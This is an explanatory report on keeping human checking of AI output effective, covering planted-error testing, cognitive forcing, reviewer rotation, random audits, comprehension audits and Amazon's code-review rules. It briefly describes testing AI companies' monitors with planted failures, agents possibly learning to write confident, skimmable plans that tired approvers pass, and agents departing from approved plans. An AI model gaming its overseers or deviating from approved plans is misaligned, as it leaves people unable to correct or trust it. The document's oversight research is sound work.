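In the Polish study, doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more likely than other adenomas to become cancer, at almost the same rate before AI was introduced (0.062 per examination) and after (0.063). This suggests that they may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the data can't rule out a rise or fall of nearly half.

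The total can also hide a change in what people find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found large adenomas more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software draws attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. The study wasn't randomized, so the two groups of patients may have differed, but a rising detection rate doesn't guarantee that doctors are finding the dangerous growths.

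Cancers that appear after an examination are a more direct measure of harm. In a conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11 percent of patients developed colorectal cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21 percent before it. If AI caused this improvement, patients benefited even if their doctors lost some skill at working without it. But other things may have changed between the two periods, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomized trial has yet shown that such software reduces cancer or deaths from it.

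Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which the same doctors work for one period with AI and one without it. Such a trial could show whether unaided detection really falls and how quickly it recovers. Testing whether doctors can still oversee the software would also require cases in which the AI is wrong.

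## Changes to the routine that keep checking effective

Airports already test security screeners with images known to contain a threat. Real weapons hardly ever turn up in hand luggage, so a screener could work for years without learning whether they would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether it was planted.

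### Planted errors

Managers can plant errors in the work to measure what share reviewers catch, which ordinary records don't show. Reviewers also see errors more often as a result, which should make them less likely to miss rare ones.

The airport data suggest that planted images are a fairly good measure of detection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of these images were also better at stopping people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items.

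A single screener's score is less dependable, because some planted images are much harder than others. After about 100 images, the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences. Reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images per person, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390, according to the standard formula for test length, which fitted their data.

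There is also some evidence that planted targets improve attention. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was smaller for the kind planted less often. A bank that plants only wrong incomes may therefore train its staff mainly to notice wrong incomes. Planted errors also have to be believable. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some of the images planted in airport baggage screening look artificial, which could make them less effective.

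AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors in this way. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research planted failures in records of agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors missed. Nobody has published a comparable test of the employees who handle the cases these monitors send them. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers comes close, but the testers were hired for the study.

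### What 96 planted errors would tell a bank

The bank that summarizes loan applications with a language model handles 50,000 a year, or about 1,000 a week. Suppose 2 percent of the summaries contain a serious error, and the bank assumes that its loan officers catch 80 percent of these. It tests that assumption by planting 20 errors a week.

To make each test summary, a staff member checks a summary against the loan application to confirm that it is correct, then introduces one error. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a procedure for testing AI's scientific judgment, uses the same order. Without the first check, staff couldn't tell whether an officer who flagged something other than the planted error had found a real mistake or raised a false alarm. Staff have to put the correct summary back in the file before anyone decides on the loan.

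The number of planted errors needed is 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the catch rate and d is the margin of error at 95 percent confidence. The bank doesn't know p, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest result. For a margin of ten percentage points, it needs 96 errors, which takes five weeks.

The bank should decide beforehand what it will do with the result. If an escaped error costs $1,000 and a check costs $5, as in the earlier examples, the check pays for itself only when officers catch at least a quarter of the errors.

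| Planted errors caught | Average loss prevented by one check | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| 77 or more (80% and up) | $16 or more | Keeps the review as it is and repeats the test in six months |
| 24 to 76 (25% to 79%) | $5 to $16 | Keeps the review, but changes how officers look for the errors they miss |
| Fewer than 24 (under 25%) | Less than $5 | Repairs the review or replaces it with another check |

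Suppose the officers catch 58 of the 96, or 60 percent. The true rate is then probably between 51 and 70 percent, so the assumed 80 percent was too high. Of the roughly 1,000 summaries a year with serious errors, the officers miss about 400, twice as many as the bank thought.

The bank then looks at which errors the officers missed. Of the 96 planted errors, 48 were wrong figures, and the officers caught 44 of them. The other 48 were omissions, such as a missing lawsuit, and the officers caught only 14. A rule requiring officers to look for debts and lawsuits in the application itself would be better than telling everyone to read more carefully. The check of the figures could stay as it is.

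Finding out whether the catch rate is falling takes more data. If the bank repeats the test with another 96 errors, a drop from 80 to 70 percent could still be chance, but a drop to 65 percent probably isn't. The bank also can't learn much about individual officers from the results. With 20 officers, each sees about five planted errors, far fewer than the 100 that gave only modest reliability at the airport.

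Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing people who oversee agents with planted errors, and suggest that those who miss one could be given a break or retraining. But they warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for performance ratings. Officers who fear for their bonus may focus on recognizing the planted errors. The airport's screeners at least knew that the software was testing them.

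### Writing down a judgment first

Officers who read the summary first may not think to look for a lawsuit it leaves out. The bank could have them list the applicant's debts and legal disputes from the application before opening the summary. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps like this, which make people think before accepting an answer.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of presenting AI advice in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Both groups followed wrong advice less often than people who received advice with an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so staff who are allowed to choose a design will probably reject the most useful ones.

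Just making people wait may not be enough to keep checking effective. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that, in visual search, a delay before people could answer did not stop them from missing rare targets. Writing down their own judgment gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but they also need a way to settle disagreements, which the pediatric radiologists at the American hospital lacked.

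Of the remedies individual reviewers can adopt, this one takes the most time, because it repeats part of the work that the AI was supposed to save. If each note takes two minutes, 1,000 applications a week take 33 hours, most of a full-time job. The bank might require the note only for large loans.

### Rotation and long runs of approvals

Airports also limit how long anyone looks at the screen. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed positions about every 20 minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to find fewer planted items after ten minutes, and the decline steepened as the shift went on. Even short breaks help people recover in many attention tasks.

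Rotating reviewers within a shift deals with tiredness. Yu and colleagues found that developers approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience. They suggest rotation for a different reason, so that no single reviewer handles too much of the agents' code. They also suggest having someone else inspect the work after a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside data on later defects. They didn't test any of these ideas. New reviewers may be more alert, but they also know less about the project.

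How long a run of approvals must be to seem unusual depends on how often approval is the right answer. If 80 percent of drafts deserve approval, a careful reviewer will approve 20 in a row only about 1 percent of the time. If 97 percent of permission prompts deserve approval, a careful user will approve 50 in a row about 22 percent of the time. A long run is therefore a reason to reread some of the approved work, but it isn't evidence that anyone was careless.

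### Fewer decisions in better places

Rotation does not change the number of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues attribute weak oversight to how developers design agents. The person using an agent must also supervise it, approving steps whenever it needs permission and relying on logs that grow faster than anyone can read. They argue that this wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires, and that developers should treat the overseer's needs as being as important as the agent's abilities.

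They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents could learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further. This is plausible, but they give no measurements showing that it happens.

They list more than twenty remedies, including enforced breaks and questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. Attaching such a question to every prompt would probably make things worse, because people would get used to it too. The alternative is to ask people for fewer, better-chosen decisions. The developer in the earlier example needed more than an hour a day to read 200 prompts properly. If only five of those prompts concern steps that can't be undone, such as deleting a live database or sending an email, reviewing just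 those five in the same time would allow about 13 minutes for each. The Swedish screening trial moved its second radiologist to the highest-risk scans for a similar reason.

Many organizations still let agents take only a few steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 systems in use, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Reviewing the agent's plan is another way to reduce the number of decisions. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, so they seem to engage with the plans. But the agent may not follow a plan after it's approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. It would be safer to have software compare the agent's actions with the plan and stop any that fall outside it.

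Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do alone and reviewing finished batches of work, so they would accept much of this. But it is unclear whether anyone can tell in advance which steps matter, since a harmless-looking change to a settings file may cause damage three steps later. People who make only five decisions a day also get less practice, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying work regularly without AI.

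### Rereading a random sample

Planted errors are invented and may differ from the model's real ones. Someone has to reread a sample of approved work to find the real errors that reviewers missed. The sample must be random, because a manager who picks suspicious cases will find more errors but can't generalize from them to the rest of the approved work.

Suppose the bank wants to show that fewer than 1 percent of approved summaries contain a serious error. By the earlier calculation, it could do so by rereading 299 and finding none. But if the officers catch 80 percent of errors, about 0.4 percent of approved summaries still contain one, and the chance of finding none in 299 is only 30 percent. A review that works well would therefore fail this test 70 percent of the time. If the bank rereads 1,000 summaries instead, it can find up to four errors and still claim fewer than 1 percent, and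 the same review would pass about 63 percent of the time. At 20 minutes per summary, rereading 299 takes about 100 hours and rereading 1,000 takes about 333. The bank may prefer a looser limit, but it should set one before it sees the results.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record, for random samples of AI output, what kind of human review each item received, how severe any defects were, and how long they took to find. The bank could keep similar records to see whether summaries that officers had compared with the application contained fewer errors than those they had only skimmed. Such records show a problem only after errors have got past review.

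### Asking people to explain what they approved

None of these measures directly tests whether people understand the work they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an oral examination for teams at leading AI companies. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. They would then examine the team at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at most.

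The team has to explain how the work is designed, how the software behaves, and why they made their main choices. At least one member must be able to answer questions on each important topic. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands.

The team can pass, pass with conditions, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues want the meetings to be free of blame, with no effect on anyone's performance review, so that people have no reason to cram or bluff.

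A small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

Nobody has piloted the idea. Bodkin and colleagues support it with a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more. They also examined public AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, review comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other code. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention to each line. However, regular contributors were also submitting almost three times as much code, and larger changes don't necessarily need proportionally more comments.

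People can also understand the work and still miss its errors. A developer might explain a program's design well but have missed a fault in line 300. The audits would be most useful against the loss of knowledge that the accounting firm discovered only when it dropped its software. A consulting firm could try a simpler version by asking a reviewer, the day after approval, to explain where a report's growth figure came from.

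### Should software do the checking?

An automated checker doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test one stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Some security specialists have concluded that human approval is the wrong safeguard. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) quotes Amazon's top security engineer as saying that "humans are not terribly consistent".

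A checker built on a language model may also flag an error in one run and miss it in the next. As with drafts, repeating the check helps only with misses that happen by chance. If the checker shares a mistaken assumption with the model that did the work, it will miss the resulting errors however often it runs.

Automated checks also tend to cover only the failures someone has thought of. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) discusses 22 incidents in one AI agent system. People noticed about 70 percent of them by looking at what users would see, while tests and automated checks caught almost none. A retrospective audit found that the system's audits would have prevented none of the incidents the first time but would have blocked 87 percent from happening again. A newer automated observer missed all four incidents the researchers had held back to test it. These numbers somewhat understate the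 value of tests, since a fault that a test stops never becomes an incident. But they suggest that people still notice new kinds of failure that automated checks miss.

One way to avoid shared blind spots is to use a checker that works differently from the model. Amazon's cloud business combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses formal logic, to find rare bugs in open-source software. Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, says this combination finds bugs the most advanced models miss, though Brooker is a vice president there. For a client report, an ordinary program that adds up the totals would also work differently from the model and would cost very little.

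Someone still has to test the checking software, but this takes much less work than reading every output. The bank could run its 96 planted errors through the software too. If the software caught nearly all the wrong figures but few of the omissions, the bank could leave the figures to it and have officers look for omissions in the summaries. The bank would need to repeat the test after every update to the software.

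### Rules that follow a failure

Workplaces also tighten their checking, often after something goes wrong. Amazon seemed to do this in March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping site. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

Amazon publicly denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that AI tools were involved in only one, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

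Amazon does appear to have tightened its controls on code changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, since a rule that covers every change to certain systems isn't a rule about AI. The evidence for this temporary, more general tightening is therefore better than the evidence for the senior-approval rule for AI-assisted changes, which remains unconfirmed. After an earlier disruption to its cloud business, Amazon had also said that it had introduced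 "mandatory peer review for production access", according to The Stack.

There is very little evidence about how long such rules last. If Amazon kept to its schedule, the reset ended around June, and Hembree's article about the failings of human approval appeared on June 30. An October memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), predicted that any definition of good AI-assisted engineering would probably look "antiquated" within a year and recommended judging engineers by long-term results. None of this shows whether the 335 systems still require two reviews.

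Letting a rule expire openly on its end date isn't oversight erosion, but managers can't tell from the date alone whether the extra review is still needed. If Amazon had planted errors during the 90 days, it could have counted how many the second reviewer caught after the first missed them, and used that count to decide whether to keep the rule.
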